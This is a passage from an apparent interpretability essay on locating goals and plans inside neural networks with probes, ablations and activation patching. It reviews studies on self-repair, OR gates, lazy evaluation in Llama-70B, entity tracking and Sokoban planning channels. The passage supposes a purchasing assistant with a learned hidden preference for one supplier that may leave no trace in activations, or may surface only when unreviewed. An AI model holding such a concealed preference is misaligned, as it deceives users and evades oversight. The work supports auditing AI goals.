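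But later layers may remove some of what earlier ones add. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared the outputs of pairs of layers on about 100,000 tokens. They used cosine similarity, which is 1 if two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. In five of seven model families, neighbouring layers averaged about −0.2. If two layers' outputs were equally large, this would mean the later one cancelled about a fifth of the earlier one.

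The effect was strongest in the first two-thirds of the layers and did not appear in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. When the researchers changed the strength of one layer's output, the next layer's correction changed to match, so the correction was a response to that output. They suggest that layers add candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, a probe that finds a goal at layer 12 may have found a candidate that layer 13 removes. An investigator should therefore check whether the same probe still works a few layers later.

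### Ranking individual components

Suppose an agent heads north in half of its runs and south in the other half, and an investigator ranks its components by how well each predicts the direction. The ranking is useful if a few components carry most of the difference between north and south runs, but it works poorly when that difference is spread across many components.

Suppose we record the average activations of N components on northward runs and on southward runs, and let a be the distance between the two lists of averages. If the difference is spread evenly, each component's average shifts by the same amount δ, so a² = Nδ² and δ = a/√N. Each activation also varies randomly from run to run with standard deviation σ, independently of the others. A single component therefore separates the two goals by a/(σ√N) standard deviations.

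A joint readout adds up all N activations, flipping signs where necessary so that every shift points the same way, and divides the sum by √N. The shifts add up to N · a/√N = a√N, which becomes a after the division. The random variations partly cancel, so their sum has a standard deviation of only σ√N, which becomes σ. The joint readout therefore separates the goals by a/σ, √N times as much as a single component does.

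With N = 100 and a = 3σ, the separation is 0.3 for one component and 3 for all of them together. If the noise follows a bell curve, this gives the following accuracies:

| Components read together | Separation in standard deviations | Share of runs classified correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 56% |
| 10 | 0.95 | 68% |
| 25 | 1.5 | 77% |
| 100 | 3 | 93% |

A component that is right 56% of the time is hard to tell from a useless one. Suppose the network has another 10,000 components that have nothing to do with the goal, and the investigator tests every component on 200 runs. About 500 of the irrelevant components would reach 56% by luck, compared with about 50 of the 100 relevant ones. If the investigator kept only the few highest scorers, most of them would be irrelevant.

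A joint readout with thousands of inputs and only 200 training runs can fit those runs perfectly by memorising chance patterns, so the investigator has to score it on new runs. The calculation also assumes that the noise is independent across components. If every pair of the 100 components had a noise correlation of 0.1 in the direction of the goal signal, the separation would fall from 3 to 3/√(1 + 99 × 0.1), or about 0.91, and no linear readout could do better.

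### Ablating one component at a time

Unlike a ranking, ablation tests what the network uses. But ablating components one at a time assumes that losing any component that matters will change the network's behavior.

Suppose two components carry the goal and either is enough by itself. The network then loses its goal only if both are removed. An investigator who ablated them one at a time, restoring the first before removing the second, would see the goal survive each time and wrongly conclude that neither component had anything to do with it.

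This arrangement is called an OR gate, and automated methods can miss part of it too. An appendix to *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes a tiny transformer in which two heads form an OR gate through the formula 1 − ReLU(1 − x − y), where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. None of three methods for finding the components behind a behaviour identified both heads.

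There are too many combinations of components to solve this by testing them all. N components form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, N(N − 1)(N − 2)/6 triples, and 2^N − 1 sets of any size. With 1,000 attention heads, there are 499,500 pairs and 166,167,000 triples. At one second per test, the pairs would take about six days and the triples more than five years. Even 100 components form about 10³⁰ sets of any size, which is too many to test.

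*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to detect OR gates with less computation. The usual procedure patches one activation from a run on an altered input into a normal run. The paper's method also does the reverse, patching one activation from the normal run into the altered run. In the two-component example, restoring either component would bring the goal back. The reverse patching adds only one test per component.

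They tried it on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the model should continue with "Mary". Cutting one of the connections they had labelled as part of an OR gate had little effect, while cutting two had a larger one. The small effect of a single cut is partly a result of their labelling method, which gave this label to connections that the usual procedure had missed. A more informative finding is that the connections into an OR gate almost always came from components with the same function, as one would expect of backups.

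Restoring single components works less well when many components add up to the goal, an arrangement Chen and colleagues call an ADDER gate. If the gate has two or three inputs, removing or restoring one at a time works. But if it has 100 equal inputs, removing or restoring one changes the total by only 1% of its full value.

Real networks contain various backups. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied another cheese-seeking mouse and found that 11 of the 128 channels in one layer tracked the cheese. They replaced the activations in all 11 channels with activations recorded from other mazes. The mouse's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in those mazes, compared with 11% when it was in the same place.

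They also tried to send the mouse to chosen squares by editing activations in mazes without cheese. Editing one channel gave an average probability of 0.647 per step along the direct path, and editing all eleven gave only slightly more, 0.695. This comparison is rough because the edits differed in strength. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, which suggests that the network had other ways of tracking the cheese.

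Backups can also change during training. In a very small language model described in *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), two attention heads attend to a word that settles the meaning of an ambiguous one. At training step 2,000, removing both heads did much more damage than removing either one alone. By the end of training, removing one of them did almost as much damage as removing both. An investigator who mapped the backups early in training would therefore have to check them again in the finished network.

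*Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) found larger groups by removing attention heads until a model showed a chosen kind of language impairment. In 50 of the 54 cases, this took at least two heads, none of which produced the impairment alone. That result follows partly from the method, which stopped at one head whenever one was enough. Restoring the heads gave stronger evidence. Across all 54 cases, the median number of correct answers on a 15-question test was 4 with the heads missing and 8 with all of them restored. Restoring only the most helpful head of those tested raised the median to just 5.5.

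### When the rest of the network compensates

Single ablations also mislead because the rest of the network compensates for them. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied this self-repair in a language model with 7 billion weights. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated its layers one at a time by replacing each layer's activations with those from other prompts.

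They measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what the layer adds to the score of the model's highest-scoring answer. The total effect is how much that score falls when the layer is ablated, including the effect of any resulting changes in later layers. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because later layers lose an input they may depend on.

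For example, when the researchers ablated attention layer 18, attention layer 20 contributed more than before. Some late MLP layers, which process each token separately, normally lower the preferred answer's score, but they lowered it less after the ablation. For ablations in the middle of the model, these reactions made up for about 70% of the loss. They were most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where they explained 92% of the variance in how the later layers' contributions changed. The 92% measures fit, not how much of the loss the model recovered.

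Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same phenomenon when they ablated single attention heads in several models on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the change in the correct token's score minus the change in the head's direct effect on that score. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Measuring only the drop in score would therefore understate the head's direct effect by 60%.

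Self-repair varied widely between heads and even between tokens for the same head. Removing a head sometimes improved the model's performance. Rushing and Nanda attribute perhaps 30% of self-repair to normalisation, a step that divides the residual stream by a number S proportional to its overall size before the model computes its final scores. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number, S′, which increases the effect of everything left in the stream. The change in score is (S/S′ − 1) × (original score) + (S/S′) × (change in direct effect). Suppose the original score is 15, the head contributes 0.5 and S/S′ is 1.02. The score then changes by 0.02 × 15 − 1.02 × 0.5 = −0.21. The 2% rescaling has offset more than half of the head's contribution, even though no other component has compensated for its removal.

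Rushing and Nanda doubted that self-repair had a single explanation, but Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, think most of it has one. They asked four language models whether statements were true, and found one or two neurons in each model that carried slightly over half of the signal behind the answer. They then varied the strength λ of this signal instead of just removing it. At λ = 1 the neuron is untouched, at λ = 0 it no longer distinguishes true statements from false ones, and at λ = −1 it has the value it would take for the opposite statement.

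They measured how much later neurons, and fixed combinations of neurons, contributed to the correct answer at each strength λ. Each one's contribution E followed a straight line, E = b + γλ, with its own constants b and γ. The signal could reach 81 of these neurons and combinations. The slope γ was reliably different from zero for 68 of them, and negative for 52 of those 68.

A neuron with a negative slope can look as if it is repairing the loss of a signal, even though it follows the same rule throughout. If b = 1 and γ = −3, it contributes −2 when the signal is at full strength and +1 when the signal is gone. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons counterweights. Their account could also explain some of the noise in earlier results, because an ordinary ablation sets the signal to a different strength on different prompts. They tested mainly one task and chose the neurons partly for their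 links to words about truth, so the proportion of counterweights elsewhere may be quite different.

Whatever causes it, self-repair is a bigger problem for finding a distributed goal than for most interpretability work. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so researchers can still identify them even when ablation understates their effects. A distributed goal has no such dominant components. If 100 components each carry 1% of it and the network makes up for 70% of each loss, every ablation will show an effect of 0.3%, which random variation between runs could easily hide. Even an investigator who measured all 100 effects precisely would find that they add up to only 30% of the total, and might waste time looking elsewhere for the rest. Changing many components together avoids some of these problems, but investigators need a way to choose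 which ones to change.

### Two ways to misread a probe

A probe that reads many components at once could still pick up information that the network does not use. Comparing the network with an untrained one would not rule this out, because training can also add information that plays no part in choosing actions.

The opposite mistake is to miss information the network does use, because the probe can't decode its format. Suppose two neurons each take the value 1 or −1, and the agent goes north when they match and south when they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, neither neuron alone predicts the direction, and each averages zero for both goals. A linear probe, which can only weight the two values and add them, gets at most three of the four combinations right, and with standard training it would do no better than chance. A probe that could multiply the two values would be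 right every time.

NicholasKees and janus describe how this can distort a conclusion. A researcher might want to know whether a network generates candidate plans, but a linear probe only tests whether it generates them in a format the probe can read. If the probe fails, the network may be using another format. A more powerful probe might read that format, but it might also perform computation that the network doesn't. Intervening can expose that mistake, because changing what the probe reads won't redirect the agent. When a probe fails, the researcher has nothing to change and can report only which kinds of probe failed on which layers.

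## Why a goal computed on demand is absent until it is needed

The deriving agent in the maze doesn't compute its goal's coordinate until partway through each step, so the coordinate can't be found before then. Programmers often delay computations in the same way, and some language models seem to do it too.

### Lazy and eager evaluation

A program computes a value eagerly if it does so as soon as it can, and lazily if it waits until something needs the value. For example, a shop's website might offer prices in forty currencies. An eager program converts the price into all forty when the shop lists a product. A lazy program stores one price and a conversion rule, and works out the price in yen only when a customer selects yen. Customers see the same prices either way, but anyone who searched the lazy program's memory before a customer selected yen would find no yen prices.

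In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (2025), Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues trace this distinction to two programming papers from 1976 and argue that language models use both strategies.

Suppose a network reads a list of 20 items, and there are 1,000 questions it might have to answer about them, such as which one is a fruit. To prepare for every question, it would have to compute 20 × 1,000 = 20,000 yes-or-no flags. If it waits for the question, it needs only 20 comparisons. Waiting takes less computation unless all 1,000 questions are asked about the same list. Preparing for combined questions, such as which item is a fruit or a vehicle, would add almost ten million flags, because 1,000 questions form 499,500 pairs.

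This comparison slightly overstates the drawbacks of the eager network. A transformer does the same amount of computation at every token whether or not anything uses the results, so computing the flags would take no extra time, though they would still take up weights and space in the residual stream. A network can also combine the two approaches by working out general facts about each item early, such as that a peach is a fruit and fits in a hand, and comparing them with the question later.

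The order of the text also matters because information in a transformer moves only from earlier tokens to later ones. If the list comes before the question, the activations at "peach" are the same whether the question turns out to be about fruit or vehicles. The network can't yet flag the right item unless it flags items for every question it might get. If the question comes first, the network needs only one flag per item.

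Waiting until the final token to judge the items can require more weights. A transformer that reads the question first can use the same weights to judge each item at that item's own token. At the final token, it can't run those weights once per item, so judging 20 items there could take 20 copies of them. If the criterion is simple, though, one attention head can check all the items at once. We should therefore expect networks to wait mainly when an attention head can do the comparison.

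### A criterion that appears at the end of the prompt

Sen Sharma and colleagues tested this with Llama-70B, a language model with 80 layers. A typical prompt listed a bus, a peach, a scooter, a phone and a pen, followed by the query, a question asking which item was the fruit, and then "Answer:". At the end of the prompt, certain attention heads in the middle layers, which the researchers call filter heads, attended mostly to the item that met the criterion.

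To find out what these heads contribute, the researchers recorded their query states at the end of one prompt, where the task was to name a fruit from a list. They then put those states into a run on another prompt, where the list was different and the task was to name a vehicle. If the query states carry the criterion "is a fruit", the model should now name the fruit in the new list instead of a vehicle.

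Changing one head often did not change the answer, partly because other heads counteracted the change. The researchers therefore used a learned mask, a method for choosing a set of components that have an effect together. It selected 79 heads, less than 2% of the model's total. When the researchers moved the query states of all 79, the model ranked the intended item above everything else on the list in 86.3% of 512 cases. They call this share "causality" and report it as 0.863. Moving the query states of 79 random heads never produced this result.

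The query states can't depend on a particular answer, because those taken from prompts that asked for a fruit but listed none still worked in 80% of cases. The researchers ran this test because the query states might have carried an answer from the first list, such as "plum", which would match an apple in the new list better than a watch. Adding the query states for "fruit" and "vehicle" together made the model pick the item that was either a fruit or a vehicle in 65% of cases. It isn't obvious why a network that had prepared a separate flag for each question would behave this way.

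The query states also carried some information about the answer's position in the original list. Averaging them over several versions of the prompt, with the answer in different positions, raised causality by 7 to 10 percentage points.

The key states hold the item information used in the comparison. In a further test, the researchers moved the "fruit" query states into the new prompt and also swapped the key states of the fruit and an unrelated item. The model then chose the unrelated item in 78% of cases. This looks like the compromise described above, in which the model works out what each item is as it reads the list, then applies the criterion once it has one.

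The same 79 heads worked almost as well for picking out a person by profession (causality 0.836), though the researchers had chosen them using only types of object. They did worse on nationality (0.504) and on which country a landmark is in (0.576). Telling the model at the start of the prompt to recall the relevant facts raised these scores to 0.625 and 0.670. The lazy comparison seems to work better when the facts it needs are already attached to the items. For rhymes, causality was only 0.041, so the model must find a word that rhymes with "glue" in some other way.

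To see whether the model needs these heads, the researchers ablated them by letting the last token draw on nothing but the marker at the start of the text. They chose a separate set of heads for each task and tested only prompts that the intact model answered correctly:

| Task | Filter heads ablated | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
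| Pick it from lettered options | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
| Pick the first matching item | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last matching item | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matching items | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether any item matches | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The filter heads matter a great deal for picking an item but little for two of the six tasks, counting items and checking whether one exists. This is surprising, because checking whether a list contains a kitchen appliance seems to need the same comparison as picking one out. The model evidently handles those two tasks by another method, which the study did not identify.

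The researchers found similar heads in three other models, but all four come from the Llama and Gemma families, and the prompts followed fixed templates. Other models may do this differently.

### The same question before the list

Llama-70B picked the right item 99.32% of the time whether the question came before or after the list. But moving the query states from one question-first prompt to another had almost no effect. In Gemma-27B, putting the question first reduced causality from 0.824 to 0.055.

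The researchers suspected that the model was now working eagerly, flagging each item as a match or a non-match as it read the list. They first tried to remove these flags by replacing the activations at each item's tokens with activations recorded when the same word appeared in neutral text, with no question. Accuracy fell to 46% on question-first prompts but stayed at 96% on question-last prompts, as expected if the latter had no flags to remove.

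They then put a flag on the wrong item. Suppose the list contains a peach, a bus, a pen and a drum, and the prompt asks for the vehicle. The researchers replaced the pen's activations with those from a run that asked for stationery, so the pen carried a flag marking it as a match. They replaced each other item's activations with those from a run in which that item did not match the question. At the same time, they replaced the activations at the last two tokens, at one layer, with those from a run that asked for the fruit.

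This gave the model three possible answers, depending on what it relied on. A model that relied on the original question should choose the bus, one that relied on the question copied into the last tokens should choose the peach, and only one that relied on flags should choose the pen. When the copying took place in the early to middle layers, Llama-70B consistently chose the item with the planted flag. When the question came after the list, planting a flag made almost no difference.

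The experiment is strong evidence that, when the question comes first, the model stores the result of each item's comparison at that item's tokens. This fits the argument about resource use, since the model needs only one flag per item once it has the question. Because the experiment replaced everything at the items' tokens, it doesn't show what form the flag takes.

The model doesn't switch completely from one method to the other. Query states moved from question-first prompts into question-last prompts still had a causality of 0.398. The criterion was therefore partly present at the end of question-first prompts, even though the flags mostly determined the answer. This may be why the model still had 46% accuracy without the flags, rather than being reduced to guessing.

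When the question comes last, the criterion seems to be in a few dozen heads at the end of the prompt, but those heads seem almost irrelevant when the question comes first. An investigator who tested only one order would miss this difference, because it doesn't show in the model's answers.

### Keeping track of boxes

A criterion for picking an item is fairly simple, but an internal search also needs a world model, and that too might be incomplete until it is needed. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied this with short texts about seven boxes. Each text lists the contents of every box, describes changes such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with an unfinished sentence such as "Box 1 contains the".

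The study compared two hypotheses. In the first, the model updates its representation of all seven boxes as it reads, so it has the contents of every box ready by the end. In the second, it gathers the contents of a box only when it reaches a query about that box.

The researchers trained two sets of linear probes on the activations at the final "the". Global probes predicted which box, if any, each of 100 possible objects was in. Local probes predicted only whether each object was in the box being asked about. Most of the 100 objects do not appear in a given text, so a probe that always predicted "not in a box" would score very well. For this reason, the researchers also scored the probes only on objects that the text mentioned.

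On those objects, the global probes in CodeLlama-13B were right less than 30% of the time (chance was about 12%), while the local probes were right almost 90% of the time (chance was about 50%). Other probes could easily identify which objects the text had mentioned, so the model had information about the other boxes' objects but apparently had not organised it by box. The larger Llama-3.1-70B showed the same pattern.

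The model might still have kept track of each box separately as its contents changed. To check, the researchers trained probes at the box number in every description of a change. These probes scored 88% on the mentioned objects, close to the 89% at the final "the", but a probe can score well by mostly answering "no" because most mentioned objects are not in the box in question. The probes at these earlier box numbers found only 29% of the objects that were in the box, and only 13% of the objects they reported were there. At the final "the", these figures were 63% and 57%. Even at the box number in the final sentence, two words before "the", they were only 36% and 9%.

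The contents of the box therefore seem to become readable just after the text names the box. But at the earlier tokens, the researchers trained probes only on the last layer, so they would have missed contents that were readable in a middle layer and then disappeared.

The models' poor performance is another reason for caution. CodeLlama-13B listed the exact contents of a non-empty box only 12.6% of the time when one change had affected it. Llama-3.1-70B scored 28.8% in the plain format, including empty boxes, but 91.3% after two worked examples. The global and local probes used the plain format. A model that can't do the task can't have an accurate picture of all seven boxes, so it would be useful to repeat the global probes in the format where Llama does well.

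The researchers also tested whether the models replay the changes one by one through their layers once they reach the final sentence. If they did, the box's earlier contents should be easiest to read in earlier layers and its final contents in later ones. Instead, both were easiest to read in about the same layers. This test used only texts for which the models had answered correctly, so poor performance can't explain the result. The models seem to combine the relevant changes in parallel.

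### What the model prepares in advance

The box study also found that the model does some of the computation before it is needed. When the model reads an instruction to remove an object, it marks that object's token with a "remove tag". Erasing this tag in an early layer made CodeLlama-13B list the removed object again. Probes also detected a similar tag at the box number's token, but erasing that tag did not bring the object back.

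The relevant tag is thus attached to the object, whichever box the text mentions. This works in ordinary texts, where each object appears only once. But the tag should cause an error if the text says that a hat is in Box 3, tells the reader to remove the hat from Box 0, and then asks about Box 3, where the hat should still be. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left out the object in 84% of such cases, and Llama-3.1-70B in 49%. Erasing the tag at the best layer corrected 66% and 59% of those errors, respectively.

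I find this more convincing than the probe results because the researchers used the mechanism to predict errors that the usual tests had not revealed. It also shows that a network can prepare some pieces of its world model in advance and assemble them only when they are needed. An investigator who examined the network before the final sentence would find remove tags but no list of what each box contains.

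Other networks do compute a complete state at every step. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) trained language models to output the order of three or five objects after each rearrangement in a series of up to 100, and the models learned to do so.

The models learned two methods, neither of which simulates the rearrangements one at a time. In one method, each layer roughly doubles the number of rearrangements combined. If a₀ to a₃ are four rearrangements, the first layer combines a₀ with a₁ and a₂ with a₃, and the second layer combines the results. This keeps the right order because (a₀a₁)(a₂a₃) = a₀a₁a₂a₃. After l layers, the activations at a token cover the last 2^l rearrangements, so seven layers are enough for 100.

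In the other method, early layers compute whether the whole series amounts to an even or odd number of swaps, which rules out half of the possible orders. Later layers then find the correct order among the remaining half by combining rearrangements as before. Which method a model learned depended on its architecture and starting weights, and sometimes only on the order of the training examples.

The difference from the box study is probably due mainly to training. Li and colleagues scored their models on the state after every rearrangement, so in effect every token was a query and delaying the work had no benefit. Another reason, which Tang and colleagues suggest, is that their texts name each object that moves, so a model can go back and retrieve it without keeping a running record. Li and colleagues leave open whether models use the same methods for situations described in ordinary language.

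Even in these eager networks, the state is missing from many activations. In the idealised version of the doubling method, a probe at layer 3 would find only the combined effect of the last eight rearrangements. The order after the sixtieth rearrangement would first appear at layer 6.

Training can also favour preparation when the answer may never be needed. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) describes an artificial task in which a transformer reads a series of random numbers xₙ and has to predict

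yₙ = zₙ · [sin(10xₙ₋₁) + … + sin(10xₙ₋₁₀)] + (1 − zₙ) · xₙ.

Here zₙ is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When zₙ is 0, the answer yₙ is the current number xₙ. When zₙ is 1, yₙ depends on the sines of the previous ten numbers. Computing sin(10xₙ) at position n doesn't help to predict yₙ, but it may help at one of the next ten positions. The model learned to compute the sines in advance, even when p was low and it would usually have to wait longer to use them. If p is 0.1, for example, a given sine has a 35% chance of never being needed, since 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

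This fits the argument about the amount of computation required. There is only one sine to prepare for each number, and leaving all ten until the end would put a lot of computation into one position. If there were 1,000 possible questions about each number, preparing all the answers in advance would be much less worthwhile.

### What carries over to goals

Together, the 79 filter heads briefly work rather like a goal slot. They carry a criterion that the rest of the network uses to choose among options, and a researcher can replace that criterion without harming the network's ability to choose.

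But the criterion came from the prompt. A worrying goal, such as an AI system's tendency to favour a particular outcome whatever the user asks for, would be a lasting product of training. Finding "is a fruit" in the query states shows how Llama-70B uses an instruction it has just received, but not whether the model has lasting goals or where its weights would hold them.

Choosing a fruit from a list is also not much of a search, because the items are already there and each one either meets the criterion or doesn't. An internal search might have to generate its own options and look several steps ahead. The study scored only the first token of the answer, so it also doesn't show how long a replaced criterion would last. The model would probably return to the original question, as the deriving agent returns to its old route, because the question is still in the prompt and the model computes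 new query states at every token.

The argument about saving computation may imply that a network with a lasting goal evaluates options before it needs to choose. A network computes answers on demand because many questions are possible and it can't predict which will come. If its goal is the same in every situation, it has only one question to answer about each option, so 20 options need only 20 flags. Such a network could judge each option as it reads it, and an investigator might find the judgements at the options' own tokens before anyone has asked for a decision.

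I would expect a game-playing network that pursues one goal at every move to represent that goal throughout, but any particular goal would be irrelevant to most of what a general language model reads. Suppose a purchasing assistant has learned to favour one supplier. It doesn't need this preference to correct the spelling in a memo, and the preference might affect its activations only when it has to choose between suppliers. The weights would always contain whatever produces the preference, just as an agent that derives its goal from a rule always contains the rule, but activations recorded during the spelling task might show no trace of the preference.

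The facts a goal depends on are even more likely to be computed on demand. An agent might always want the watch but work out which box contains it only when it has to open one. Someone who looked for "the watch is in Box 1" before then could wrongly conclude that the agent did not use the watch's location.

The findings about timing therefore carry over best from these studies. When a probe finds no goal, the recording may have been taken too early, or from the wrong token given the order of the text.

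### Varying the query

An investigator should therefore vary the query and record where and when the answer appears. Suppose she wants to know how the purchasing assistant uses a criterion such as "cheapest" or "fastest delivery". She could write many lists of suppliers and pair each list with each criterion, so that the right supplier depends on both. She should put the criterion before the list in half the prompts and after it in the other half, and include some prompts that never ask for a choice. Then she can record the activations at every layer and token, and test whether a probe at each point can predict the right supplier on new prompts.

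If the answer appears at the suppliers' tokens when the criterion comes first, but only at the end when the criterion comes last, the assistant is probably switching between eager and lazy evaluation, as Llama-70B does. If the probe can predict a preferred supplier even in the prompts that ask for no choice, it may be picking up a more lasting preference, or just a fact about the suppliers that serves as a shortcut. Telling these apart would require an intervention.

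The question-last prompts provide a check on the experiment. The activations at the suppliers' tokens can't depend on the criterion, because it comes later. If a probe there seems to predict the criterion, the earlier text must be correlated with it, perhaps because lists with many discounts more often come with "cheapest".

The investigator should avoid averaging activations over a whole prompt. If the answer is readable at only 2 of 200 tokens, averaging makes the signal 100 times smaller but makes random noise that is independent across tokens only about 14 times smaller. The signal-to-noise ratio is then about seven times lower than at either of those two tokens.

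The layer matters just as much when a researcher intervenes. Sen Sharma and colleagues copied all the activations at the last two tokens from one question-last prompt into another, one layer at a time. In layers 30 to 55, this transferred the criterion, and the model picked the matching item from the second prompt's list in up to about 70% of cases. After layer 60, it transferred the finished answer, so the model named an item from the first prompt's list. If both prompts had used the same list, these results would have looked identical, and a researcher could have mistaken a copied answer for a changed criterion. The two prompts should therefore contain different options, and at least one option in the second should meet the transferred criterion.

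The query for a lasting goal is harder to identify. It might be an internal event, such as detecting that a choice is possible, and may not correspond to any sentence in the prompt. The investigator can compare moments when the suspected goal would change the network's behaviour with similar moments when it would not. For the purchasing assistant, she could compare a choice between two suppliers with a request to put the same two names in alphabetical order. If the preference appears only when there is a choice to make, she has found a query that triggers it. If it appears in neither case, she still has to consider queries she hasn't tried, such as a choice that involves a much larger order or one that nobody will review.

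## Following goals and plans while the network computes

An investigator who knows which query makes a network compute its goal still has to find out when and where the goal appears. She can choose a candidate goal or plan, record the activations at every layer and step, and train a separate probe on each set. A step is a token in a transformer, or one round of computation in a recurrent network, which runs the same layers repeatedly and carries activations from each round to the next.

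### Setting up the probes

The candidate goal or plan must differ between runs, and the investigator must be able to label it without looking inside the network. For a maze agent's goal, the label might be the corner that contains the exit. Labels for a plan usually come from what the network does later, such as the next five squares the agent steps onto. These labels need care because a probe will usually predict an action better just before it happens, even if the network only reacts to what is in front of it.

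Each layer and step needs its own probe because a network can change the format of a fact as it computes. If a probe trained at layer 10 fails at layer 20, but a new probe trained at layer 20 succeeds, the fact is still there in another format.

The probe must also be too small to do the planning itself, or it could output a route that the network never computed. To check for this, the investigator can train the same kind of probe on the raw input. If S(l,t) is the probe's score at layer l and step t, and S₀ is the score of the probe trained on the input, only the difference S(l,t) − S₀ is evidence of work by the network. Some of that difference may still come from layers that only rearrange the input into a form the probe can use more easily, so she should also test an untrained copy of the network, as the researchers did with the cheese-seeking mouse. Repeating the experiment with smaller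 and larger probes also helps, since a probe that did the planning itself should improve as it grows.

She can then plot the differences on a grid of layers and steps, which should show the deriving agent's coordinate appearing and fading within each step.

Some points on a plot this large will be high by chance. A model with 80 layers and a prompt of 200 tokens needs 16,000 probes. If there is no signal at any of these points, and each probe is tested on a yes-or-no question over 200 runs, the best one will still score about 64%. The investigator should therefore confirm any peak on new runs.

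### Decoding plans in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to a network that plays Sokoban. The player has to push four boxes onto four marked squares in an eight-by-eight grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC. It has three recurrent layers, each storing 32 numbers for every square of the grid. Before each move, the network runs all three layers three times, and each round is called a "tick". Its designers gave it no search procedure and no explicit model of how boxes move, so any ability to plan comes from training on rewards. Earlier work showed that DRC networks solve more puzzles when they have extra time to compute before moving.

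The researchers labelled every square with the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each label is up, down, left or right, or "never" if the event won't happen. Together, the labels for the whole board amount to a plan.

Their main probes took only the 32 numbers at one square and chose among the five answers, which requires 32 × 5 = 160 weights. A probe this small can't trace a route around walls, and the same kind of probe did far worse on the raw input. Using a three-by-three patch of squares helped a lot on the raw input but hardly at all on the activations, so the network seems to keep each part of the plan at the square it concerns. The right answer for most squares is "never", so the researchers used a score that counts the five answers equally.

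To watch the plan develop, they made the agent stand still for its first five steps, which gave the network 15 extra ticks. Across 1,000 episodes, the probes' scores rose during these ticks. The decoded plans grew forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares, often several at once. In some levels, the network first planned an obvious route, then replaced it with a longer one when the first turned out to be blocked.

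The rising score shows that the plan gets closer to what the agent later does. The researchers treat this as a sign that the plan improves, but the score would also rise if the network were gradually settling on a bad route. The better evidence for improvement is that the extra time also helps the network solve puzzles. The network's plans and its ability to use extra time developed together. Among versions from early in training, those whose plans were easier to decode gained more from the five extra steps.

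The researchers then altered the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations at squares on the short route. At the start of the long route, they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. If the network uses the plan that the probes decode, it should take the long route.

| Layer changed | Agent walks the long route | With random weights | Agent pushes the box the long way | With random weights |
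|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights gave very uneven results, but the probes' weights did better at every layer. The researchers repeated the "never" change at every step, so the experiment doesn't show how long the network would keep an altered plan after a single change.

### Reading the plan straight from the channels

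Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the plans of another DRC network without probes. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and identified 59 as "path channels". A box-down channel, for example, is highly active at a square if the network is going to push a box down from there.

They tested these labels by erasing the value a channel carried over from the previous step, while letting the network recompute the channel's value from the current input and the other channels. Doing this to the 59 path channels reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%. The drop was 10.5% for the other 37 channels and 41.3% for 37 randomly chosen path channels.

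Taufeeque and colleagues also edited channels to make the agent take a different next move. Editing the box-movement channels worked 86.3% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a probe-based method. For agent-movement channels, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. They think probes do worse because they also give weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. This explanation fits the agent-movement results much better than the box-movement results, where the uncertainty ranges overlap.

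The network uses separate channels for the near and distant future. Suppose two boxes have to cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. The short-term channel for rightward pushes is active at that square first, while a long-term channel holds the later downward push. Once the first box has passed, the downward push moves into a short-term channel. An investigator who recorded only the short-term channels would wrongly conclude that the network hadn't planned the second push until then.

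The paper also explains how the plans grow. The network updates each square with kernels, small grids of weights that compute the square's new activation from its neighbours' activations. The same kernels apply everywhere on the board. Some extend a path forward by activating the next square in the same direction. Others extend it backward from a marked square, and weaker kernels add turns. When a path runs into a wall, negative activation travels back along it and erases the last part, so another route can take over. If two routes compete for the same box, the more active one suppresses the other.

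In one level with two equally good routes, both were visible at first, and the network chose between them within two steps. In another, when the researchers forced the activation at a wall to be positive, the network planned a route straight through the wall. Multiplying the path-extending weights by 1.4 let a network trained on 10-by-10 boards solve a 40-by-40 board. These experiments make the explanation convincing, and its main parts also held for four other networks trained from different starting weights.

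### What the Sokoban plans reveal about the goal

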